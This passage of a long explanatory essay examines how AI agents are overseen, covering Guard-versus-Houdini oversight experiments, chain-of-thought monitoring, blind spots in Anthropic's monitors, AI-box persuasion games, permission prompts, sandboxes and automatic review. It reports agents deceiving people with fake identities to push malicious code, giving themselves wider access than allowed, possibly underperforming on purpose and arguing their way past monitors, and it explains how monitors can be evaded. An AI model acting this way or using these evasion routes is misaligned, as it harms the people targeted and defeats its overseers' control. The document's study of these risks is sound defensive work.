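How much ability matters is partly a question for experiment. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They scored the players with the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players from their results. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

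*p* = 1 / (1 + 10ˣ), where *x* = (*H* − *G*) / 400.

The Guard wins half its games against an equally rated opponent, 24% when it is 200 points behind, about 9% at 400 points, and about 1% at 800.

These ratings measure skill at one game and in one role, so a model has a different rating as a Guard than as a Houdini. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability *g* in three stages:

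- below some level *g*₁, the model can't play and extra ability makes no difference;
- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line, by *α* points for each point of general ability;
- above *g*₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can.

They first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. The results roughly followed the three stages, with no further improvement among models that had found the winning strategy.

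The last stage is encouraging for simple monitors such as the retailer's gateway, which already compares addresses as well as any system could. A more capable agent could still look for a way around the gateway, but that would be a different game from defeating the address comparison.

The four main games are closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. The killer removes a player each night, and the survivors discuss and vote each day. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge without access to the source material picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that must still pass its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it, while a third model narrates what happens over five simulated months.

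Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. In Chatbot Arena, a gap of that size means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

| Game | Which side gains from more ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both, but the villagers gain more | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge | 51.7% |
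| Backdoor Code | Both, but the Houdini gains more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest rate, but 51.7% is close to no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The other three rates are very low and fall further as the gap widens.

The details are less discouraging than the totals. In Backdoor Code, even the best Houdinis beat the weakest Guards only about half the time. More capable models won more often mainly because more of their flaws worked. Once a flaw worked, a more capable model was no more likely to get it past the Guard. In Wargames, greater ability barely helped the escaping AI. The monitor's success rate in that game is low because of its rules and because the monitor is weak, and a better monitor would raise it.

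The estimates already allow for chains of Guards, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the overall chance of success is the product of the links' chances. Suppose Guards lead equally capable Houdinis by 400 points, and a Houdini's extra ability exactly cancels that lead. A single Guard has a 50% chance. With one model in between, each of the two links has a 76% chance, which makes 58% overall. With two models in between, the overall chance drops to 56%. If Guards have no such lead and the Houdini has the same extra ability, a single Guard has a 9% chance and a chain of two links has 6%. Chains therefore help only when checking is already easier than hiding, and otherwise lower the chance of success.

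Engels and colleagues also considered what happens when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each round has a probability *p* of permanent failure, the chance of keeping control after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one round a month and a 1% chance of failure in each, that chance falls to half in just under six years. Halberstadt's argument concerns the agent's slips, but the operators also have little room for error.

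### How far the games stand for the real thing

These percentages don't estimate how often a real monitor would stop a real escape. The Houdinis were ordinary models told to deceive, rather than models trained to do so. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and real attacks can involve many files. The fitted lines also describe models from early 2025 or before, and current models are far more capable.

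Wargames is probably the least realistic, though it sounds the most relevant. The players submit lists of planned actions, and the narrator decides what happens. The narrator kept inventing a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, who was the target of the AI's manipulation in 12% of the transcripts. Writing a good escape story takes different skills from breaking into a server or guarding one. The monitor also had no fixed rules that could stop an action regardless of the narrator's judgment.

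The study is more useful for its method than for its numbers. It suggests that designers should look for checks where the Guard starts well ahead and gains more from added ability than the Houdini does. Searching for new administrator accounts fits that description much better than reading a long program for hidden flaws.

### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

A written chain of thought gives a weaker monitor evidence that most of these games don't provide. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues ran the founding experiment, in which a weaker model read a stronger one's reasoning to look for misbehaviour. They also trained the stronger model against the monitor. Citing their work, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such training might make the reasoning a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. It could also teach a model to reason more safely, so the paper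 calls for more research on the trade-off.

Developers can apply this pressure unintentionally. Rewarding only final answers that look good may still change the reasoning, because the same part of the model produces both the reasoning and the answers. Training that rewards only correct results can also let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language, since the model gets no extra reward for readable text.

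Anthropic tries not to train against a model's reasoning, according to its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. But a technical error let the software that assigns rewards read the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference this made, but thinks it could have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

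In the same report, Opus 4.6 monitored the stronger Mythos Preview on tests that give a model an ordinary job and a secret harmful one to do alongside it. Opus 4.6 flagged 97% of attempts at the secret job when Mythos Preview reasoned in writing first, and 94% when it did not. The difference is small, perhaps because the monitor could read the actions in both cases. On a second test, letting the monitor write out its own reasoning before giving a verdict raised detection from 70% to 93% among 69 runs in which Mythos Preview achieved the secret objective. A weaker monitor can apparently make up for some of the gap in ability by reasoning for longer.

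Mythos Preview was still bad at hiding in its reasoning, but better than earlier models. On one of these tests, it completed the secret job unnoticed in 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, up from about 0%. At that rate, an agent would need about 18 independent tries for an even chance of at least one hidden success, and its other tries would mostly fail or give it away. The test may be harder than real life, because the secret job is written in the instructions and is easy for a model to let slip. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model was deliberately doing badly.

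Anthropic found no sign that the model was using a private code, at least in mathematics. It solved problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. It could also do only a little without writing out its reasoning. The February report put Opus 4.6's limit without written reasoning at maths problems that take a person roughly three minutes, which it got right half the time.

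Whether more capable models rely less on their written reasoning depends on how hard the task is for them. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested this by altering steps in models' reasoning and checking whether their answers changed to match. On problems that needed more steps than the models could do internally, larger models followed the altered steps more consistently and almost never corrected them without saying so. Earlier studies had found that larger models often rely less on their reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a large model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down. So a more capable agent may be easier to monitor on tasks that are hard for it, but fewer tasks will be hard. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the models had no reason to hide anything.

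### Anthropic's tests of its own monitors

The results depend heavily on who wrote the attacks. In the February report, Anthropic tested the monitor for its internal coding agents on staged attacks. The monitor flagged 91% of the 187 runs in one set, all 37 in another and 98% of the 46 in a third. It also flagged five real runs that staff had edited by hand.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a much worse result on a harder test. Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran each one against its monitoring ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time.

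That leaves 12 attacks that it caught at least once but not always, so the average detection rate for a single trial must be between 23% and 47%. If the rate were 35% and every attack were equally easy to catch, each attack would have about a 1 in 75 chance of getting through all ten trials. Probably at most one attack would then have done so, but 20 did.

The monitor's misses are not independent, because they depend much more on the attack than on luck. This undermines the argument that a single slip is enough. Running the same monitor again, or waiting for the agent to repeat the same sort of step, adds little if the monitor doesn't recognise that sort of step. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so they don't show how common such blind spots are in ordinary work, but an agent trying to hide would look for them.

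Outside testers have also found gaps. For example, a METR staff member devised a type of attack that the Mythos Preview monitor almost never flagged.

Catching an attack at the first stage isn't enough either, because later filtering can discard it. In February, Anthropic's internal monitor was raising about 10,000 alarms a week. A researcher read about 20 of the transcripts and summaries of others, so other programs had to filter out the rest. When Anthropic mixed five staged attacks into a day of Mythos Preview's traffic, four of them got through this filtering to human reviewers. The August 2026 version looked less reliable. The blogger thezvi (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the tests it also discarded most of the real attacks.

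### Does a tripwire have to be secret?

Tallinn wanted tripwires to stay under the radar of the system they guarded. Whether they need to depends on what the check does.

| Check | What happens if the agent knows about it |
|---|---|
| Gateway with a list of two addresses | It still refuses every other address |
| False password in a configuration file | The agent leaves the password alone |
| Alarm for unusually heavy traffic | The agent may keep its traffic below the limit |
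| Language model that reads the log | It works unless the agent knows of something it misses |

Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system's design except the secret key. Unlike most other monitors, the gateway meets that standard. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of Mythos Preview relied significantly on "security by obscurity". The monitoring had gaps in coverage that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict, and there were simple ways to turn it off. Anthropic removed the details from the public report so that future models would not find them in searches or training data.

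Anthropic's evidence that these weaknesses were still secret is that Mythos Preview didn't mention them when asked to guess the monitor's most important ones. According to thezvi, two later models didn't either. This is reassuring if the model is cooperative, but a model that planned to use a weakness would have a good reason not to mention it, so its omission is little evidence about the case the staff are worried about.

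Secrecy also makes outside review harder. Experts can't assess a monitor without knowing its gaps, and the next model may learn from anything they publish. Secrecy will be harder to maintain as AI agents do more of a company's programming, since an agent that works on the monitor's code can read it.

Unpredictable checks are a better solution where they are possible. Thezvi suggests giving every output at least a small random chance of inspection, however harmless it seems, so that an agent can never count on going unchecked. The retailer could publish this rule and keep only the random choices secret. If it inspected 5% of steps and its monitor recognised 80% of the bad ones it inspected, each bad step would have a 4% chance of setting off an alarm. An agent that took 50 such steps would have an 87% chance of setting off at least one. However, randomness only hides which steps will be inspected,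 so it wouldn't have helped with the 20 attacks that Anthropic's monitoring missed every time it checked them.

### When failed attempts teach the next system

A monitor that reviews logs after the event can afford to miss some attacks if the agent keeps trying. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview, if it attacked at all, would probably do so more than once, and supported this with a calculation. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each with the same probability. To have the best chance of attacking exactly once, it should use a probability of 1/*n*. Even then, the chance of exactly one attack is only

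(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹,

which falls towards 37% as *n* grows. The other 63% covers no attacks and repeated attacks.

This is less comforting than it sounds, because more than half of that 63% is the chance that the model never attacks, leaving nothing to catch. Among models that attack at least once at this rate, about 58% attack only once. Anthropic is right that a model would struggle to choose its rate so precisely. But repeated attacks become likely only at a higher rate, and a cautious model would attack less often.

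Repeated tries also help an attacker that can learn from them. Anthropic took examples of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to make them harder to detect. With a single try, detection fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough to rate it as severe. With up to 50 tries and feedback from the monitor, about 40% of the types dropped below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against this monitor.

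A company can still unintentionally select for agents that its monitor misses. Suppose it trains 100 versions of an agent, ten of which habitually collect passwords, and its monitor catches eight of the ten. The company discards those eight. Only two of the remaining 92 are bad, so the company is clearly safer than before. But both are of a kind that the monitor misses, so the monitor's detection rate for the remaining bad versions has fallen from 80% to almost nothing. The staff would be wrong to treat a lack of further alerts as new evidence that the other versions are safe.

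Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping the data it uses to correct a model separate from the monitors that find the problem. When monitoring reveals bad behaviour, staff look for the cause, build a simple test for it, and then write new training tasks that resemble neither the test nor the original incident. For example, during early use inside the company, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself wider access than it should have. The tasks Anthropic added in response reward the model only for avoiding such behaviour, not for finishing the job, so doing the same thing more discreetly earns no reward.

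Thezvi doubts that this is enough, and argues that a company that uses its monitors as anything except a last-resort alarm will end up selecting for models that hide. That is probably too strict, since a company that never learned from its alarms would keep producing the same faults. Anthropic accepts that the monitors' findings indirectly influence training. A company could reserve one monitor for checking the finished model, but that monitor would also influence training once the company changed the model in response to its findings.

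## Could the system talk its way past the people or the monitor?

Most of the safeguards described so far leave some decision to a person. The retailer's gateway blocks every unlisted address, but an employee maintains the list. The Claude Code classifier hands over to a person after repeated blocks. An agent that can't find a flaw in the software could try social engineering, which means getting past a safeguard by persuading or deceiving whoever operates it.

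### The AI-box games

In 2002, many people who worried about advanced AI thought they could keep it in sealed hardware and talk to it only through a text channel. Yudkowsky replied that an AI well beyond human intelligence would convince its keepers to let it out. "Humans are not secure," he wrote. His opponents said they could always refuse, so he offered to play the AI and try to convince them.

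The two players talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum ($10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July). Those two games had almost no other rules, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may resist in any way, including by ignoring a good argument.

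*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, reports that Yudkowsky won three games out of five. The players publish only the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted the transcripts kept secret because he thought anyone who read one would decide that the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them.

If the players reported honestly, the games show that at least some people who have firmly decided to refuse can be persuaded within a few hours. Yudkowsky had a policy of playing only people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, which makes his wins more impressive. But outsiders can't check whether he used an argument that a real AI could use. They also can't rule out that a gatekeeper gave in as a favour, to make other people take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal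 evidence".

The games are even less useful for estimating how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three losses would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Later games haven't established the rate either, because the players were self-selected and sometimes changed the rules. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and thought getting out was much easier than most people assume.

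*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI's success rate at about half, but says this is hard to reconcile with everyday experience. For example, if a few hours of conversation could so easily overcome a firm commitment, the many persuasive people in prison would often talk guards into letting them out, but this rarely happens.

One explanation is that a real guard has much more to lose than $10, and the rules also remove most of a real guard's defences. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say it has provided one, and both players must treat the cure as real. The retailer's staff could end the conversation, call a colleague or test the claim. In other ways the game is harder for the AI than real life would be, because tricks don't count and a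 human plays the AI. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more.

### Manipulation by a system that only answers questions

The Oracle AI paper considers an AI that can act only by answering questions in text, which is close to what Karnofsky called a tool. Armstrong and colleagues worry that its answers could still influence the people who read them. It could sway even altruistic people by offering a world without poverty or disease. It could find each person's weaknesses and exploit rivalries between people. It could also supply useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off.

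The paper still recommends confinement, since physical barriers at least rule out the other ways of escaping. It prefers "dumb" barriers, on the grounds that an AI might hack a sophisticated lock but can't kick down a wall. It then adds several precautions against manipulation:

- restrict the answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined";
- reset the system after each run, so that it can't carry out a long plan;
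- check a random selection of answers, chosen only after the system has given them;
- put the same question to several different systems that can't communicate, since a lie works only if they all tell the same one.

If people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all answers are wrong. Random checks work well against a system that lies often. But a system that lies in only one answer in 10,000 would pass the same test about 90% of the time, and a single lie about the right question might be enough. The checks are also limited to answers that people can work out for themselves.

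The paper describes checks of this kind as probably too uncertain to rely on, and giving the system safe motives as more promising. That seems right for a superintelligent system. But the retailer's agent is less capable, and the retailer's staff face an easier question, because they only have to decide whether the agent may use a particular database.

### Changing an opinion and opening the gate

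In controlled experiments since 2025, language models have often changed people's opinions in short conversations as much as human persuaders did, and sometimes more. But changing an opinion is much easier than getting someone to release a dangerous system. Suppose an agent's message raises an administrator's confidence that a request is safe from 40 to 50 out of 100. That would be a substantial effect in an experiment, but an administrator who approves requests only at 90 or above would still refuse. The administrator might also lose their job for approving a dangerous request, whereas volunteers in an experiment usually lose nothing by changing their minds.

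Average effects can understate the danger too, because an agent may need to persuade only one person. It doesn't have to be very persuasive to do that if it can contact many people. If 1% of employees would give way and the agent approached 100 of them separately, the chance that at least one gave way would be about 63%.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an agent used social engineering on a real person without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had challenged seven models to hack a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, including ten in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

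In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model had first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

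AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the run doesn't show how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use. The agent had not broken out of its sandbox. In some runs, mistaken instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

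The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but a simple monitor did not raise the alarm until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitor on the agents' actions, and says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

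The people Mythos 5 tried to persuade did well. Unlike a gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game, the maintainer didn't have to keep talking. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment instead of relying on the agent's account. This one case is encouraging, but a busier maintainer might have approved the change. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

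An agent can also pressure people without persuading them, which may be harder for a gatekeeper to withstand than two hours of polite argument. Anthropic describes an earlier incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind.

### Would a clearer warning have stopped it?

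During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the test. If it was simply mistaken, better information should have stopped it. To test this at AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) replayed the case with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach the internet. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

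After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when allowed to carry on with the task, it attacked in every observed trial, even with 16 additions. With a further section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would cause harm.

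This matters for any safeguard that relies on questioning the agent. If the retailer's staff asked the agent whether using someone else's password is wrong, a correct answer would be weak evidence that the agent wouldn't do it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. None of the other six models exceeded 8%. Two of Anthropic's newer models had much lower rates, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

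It isn't clear why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because the model usually stated that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

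A low rate can also be due to the difficulty of the attack, which is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

### Can a program be persuaded?

Agents can write text meant to persuade a monitor that reads language, and some have already done so. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight other runs from the AISI test, and that in five of them Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to influence the verdict. Agents can also influence one another, for instance by falsely claiming that somebody has authorised an action.

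An agent may mislead a monitor without trying to. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of them in favor of the maintainer being simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

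They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. A monitor that reads such reasoning finds an explanation of why the action is permitted and no sign of a plan to deceive. Järviniemi and colleagues write that, in a separate incident Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor for reviewing logs afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified its actions.

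This complicates the case for reading an agent's chain of thought, even though doing so improved detection in OpenAI's tests. The reasoning makes misbehavior easier to detect when it reveals a bad motive, but harder when it contains a convincing excuse.

An agent can't talk its way past a fixed rule, because the rule doesn't interpret what the agent writes. But the rule can't catch a case that its author didn't foresee.

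| What happens | Gateway with a list of two addresses | Monitor that reads language |
|---|---|---|
| The agent argues that it urgently needs an unlisted address | Refuses | May be convinced |
| The exchange-rate service moves to a new address | Refuses, although the connection is harmless | May recognise that it is the same service |
| The agent sends customer records to a listed address | Allows it | May notice the records |

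In the second row, somebody has to update the list, so the agent could try social engineering. The gateway is still useful because it limits the agent's targets to the few people who can update the list.

### Making persuasion harder

Restricting what an agent can say to the people or programs that judge it gives it fewer chances to persuade them. Under the Oracle AI paper's limit of three possible answers, a system would need three replies to spell out each character of a message, since three replies give 27 combinations, enough for 26 letters and a space. A plea of 100 characters would take 300 replies. The retailer could similarly have the agent request access by choosing a database, a type of access and a length of time from a form, with no space for an argument.

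A monitor that can answer only yes or no can't pass the agent's argument on to the staff, but the agent can still convince the monitor itself. The staff also don't see the monitor's reasons, which they need when it blocks honest work. The retailer could store those reasons for a later review and act only on the verdict.

A more direct approach is to hide the agent's explanations from the monitor, so that it sees only the retailer's instructions, the permissions and the agent's actions. The agent could still try to persuade the monitor through text in a file name or a command. The monitor would also miss any warning signs in the agent's reasoning.

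The retailer could still catch those signs by running both kinds of monitor and using the higher of their two scores, so that an explanation could raise the score based on actions alone but never lower it. If the monitor that sees only actions rated the copied password 70 out of 100 for danger, and the one that reads the agent's explanation rated it 20, the final score would be 70. If the explanation instead revealed a plan to keep a way back in, the second monitor might give 95, which would become the final score.

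Ignoring the agent's explanations would cause more false alarms, since some of them are honest. The retailer could check some explanations against the facts. If the agent says its login has expired, a simple program can look up the expiry date. The member of the public who opened the suspicious code in isolation made a similar check.

Requiring two approvals helps if the two reviewers have different weaknesses. If an agent could persuade each of them 10% of the time, independently, it would persuade both only 1% of the time. But if one argument in 20 worked on everybody, the agent would persuade both at least 5% of the time. Two copies of the same language model would probably share many weaknesses, while a person and a fixed rule would share few. A second reviewer who never speaks to the agent would be even harder to persuade, because the agent couldn't adapt its argument to that reviewer's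 objections. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, but left it to others to try.

Requiring two approvals also causes more delay. If each reviewer wrongly refused 5% of legitimate requests, almost 10% would fail. Reviewers who approve requests out of habit would add little protection, however many there were.

In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 invented several people to support its code, so it could easily have satisfied a rule that counted approvals from any account. The retailer would also need to limit approvals to named employees, using accounts that the agent can neither create nor use. If the agent had already copied one of their passwords, only one of two approvals might come from a person.

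## Do permission prompts and quarantine work?

Limiting approvals to named employees helps only if the agent needs their approval and they read its requests before approving them. Whether it needs approval depends on how much access it starts with. The principle of least privilege is that every person and program should have only the access that the current job requires. Microsoft's *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to User Accounts on Windows XP* advises companies to have everyone log on with a limited account, and to let administrators use their extra privileges only for administrative tasks. A virus that gets into a limited account can do much less damage.

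A permission prompt handles requests for access beyond what the agent was given at the start. In the data task, the agent starts with access to one database, one folder and two addresses. It can't read one of the sales tables, so it asks for administrator rights, and the program running it pauses until someone answers. If the staff refuse, the summary will be incomplete. If they approve, the agent will be able to create accounts and alter the logs. The best answer is to let it read the missing table until the summary is finished, but a prompt with only "approve" and "refuse" doesn't offer that option, and someone would have to find out why the agent asked.

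How long an approval lasts matters too. According to OpenAI, users of its coding agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second option reduces interruptions, but it also covers requests that nobody has seen yet. If the retailer's staff approved all database commands to fix the missing table, they would also be approving a later command to create an account.

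### What people do with prompts

In 2011, when someone installed an app on an Android phone, the phone listed the permissions the app requested, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. They advertised the observed sessions as interviews about how people choose apps, to avoid prompting participants to think about security.

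In both the survey and the observed group, 17% of people paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. In the observed group, 42% didn't know the permissions existed. When asked what three permissions allowed an app to do, only 3% of survey respondents got all three right. Most survey respondents said they had turned down an app at least once because of its permissions, but only 20% of the observed group could describe a specific case.

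About a fifth of the observed group did notice permissions and understand them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people could protect everyone else by writing reviews. That could work for an app that millions of people install, but nobody outside the retailer will see its agent's request for administrator rights.

Windows users did no better. In 2007 Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which asks for approval when a program needs administrator rights. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* says it was meant to let more people use ordinary accounts, which in earlier versions of Windows had often "ranged from painful to useless". Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied and interviewed 45 users, all of whom were using administrator accounts. Of these users, 69% did not use the approval system correctly, and 91% were unaware of the benefits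 of limited accounts or the risks of powerful ones, which left them little reason to treat the prompt as more than an obstacle.

Developers who use coding agents know much more about computers than these users did, but they see far more prompts. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, the setting in which its classifier replaces most prompts, and 97% according to Anthropic's August 2026 account. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence, and suggests that they read plans but approve individual commands without reading them closely.

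Repetition probably explains part of this, through habituation, the tendency to stop noticing a signal after seeing it many times without consequence. Anthropic measured habituation in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

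The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click through quickly see more prompts. And Anthropic makes the classifier that performed best in the comparison. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

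Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt may show a command that runs a script but not what the script will do, so a careful reviewer would have to open the script and read it.

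Showing people more prompts can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found this by modelling a reviewer who tires, but it did not test real people. In an invented example, an agent takes ten bad actions in a day. One guard sends the reviewer the 20 most suspicious actions, including six of the bad ones. The reviewer stays alert and catches 80% of the six, or about five. Another guard sends 200 actions, including all ten bad ones, but the reviewer tires and catches only 20% of the ten, or two.

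### Asking less often

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts without giving the agent more power. The operators decide in advance which files and network addresses the agent may use, the operating system enforces those limits, and the agent works freely inside them. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code.

Anthropic points out that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can change any file could probably find a way to gain network access.

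The web version of Claude Code also keeps important credentials out of the sandbox. To upload code, the agent sends a request to a separate program, using a credential that works only with that program. The program checks the request, including which branch the agent is trying to change, and then adds the real credential. If the retailer's database worked like this, the configuration file would contain no password for the agent to copy. This is a much better safeguard than asking a tired employee whether the agent may read the file.

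Every useful sandbox has some openings. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever data it can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led the company to revise its designs.

### Replacing the reviewer with a program

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. A second model reviews any action that would take the agent outside its sandbox, and allows or blocks it based on the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review replaces the reviewer but doesn't give the agent any new permissions.

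*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, but a model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

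These figures measure convenience. To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues used mostly artificial cases, and Auto-review refused 90.3% of those in which the agent was over-eager. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but users approve nearly everything, so this is weak evidence of good judgement. The researchers warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't run. The agents that broke out in July 2026 ran without Auto-review. OpenAI later tried it on records of their work and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

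Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of over-eager actions in its first tests. Anthropic has since reported results on artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

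Independent tests have been much less favourable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier by design doesn't review. Even on the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

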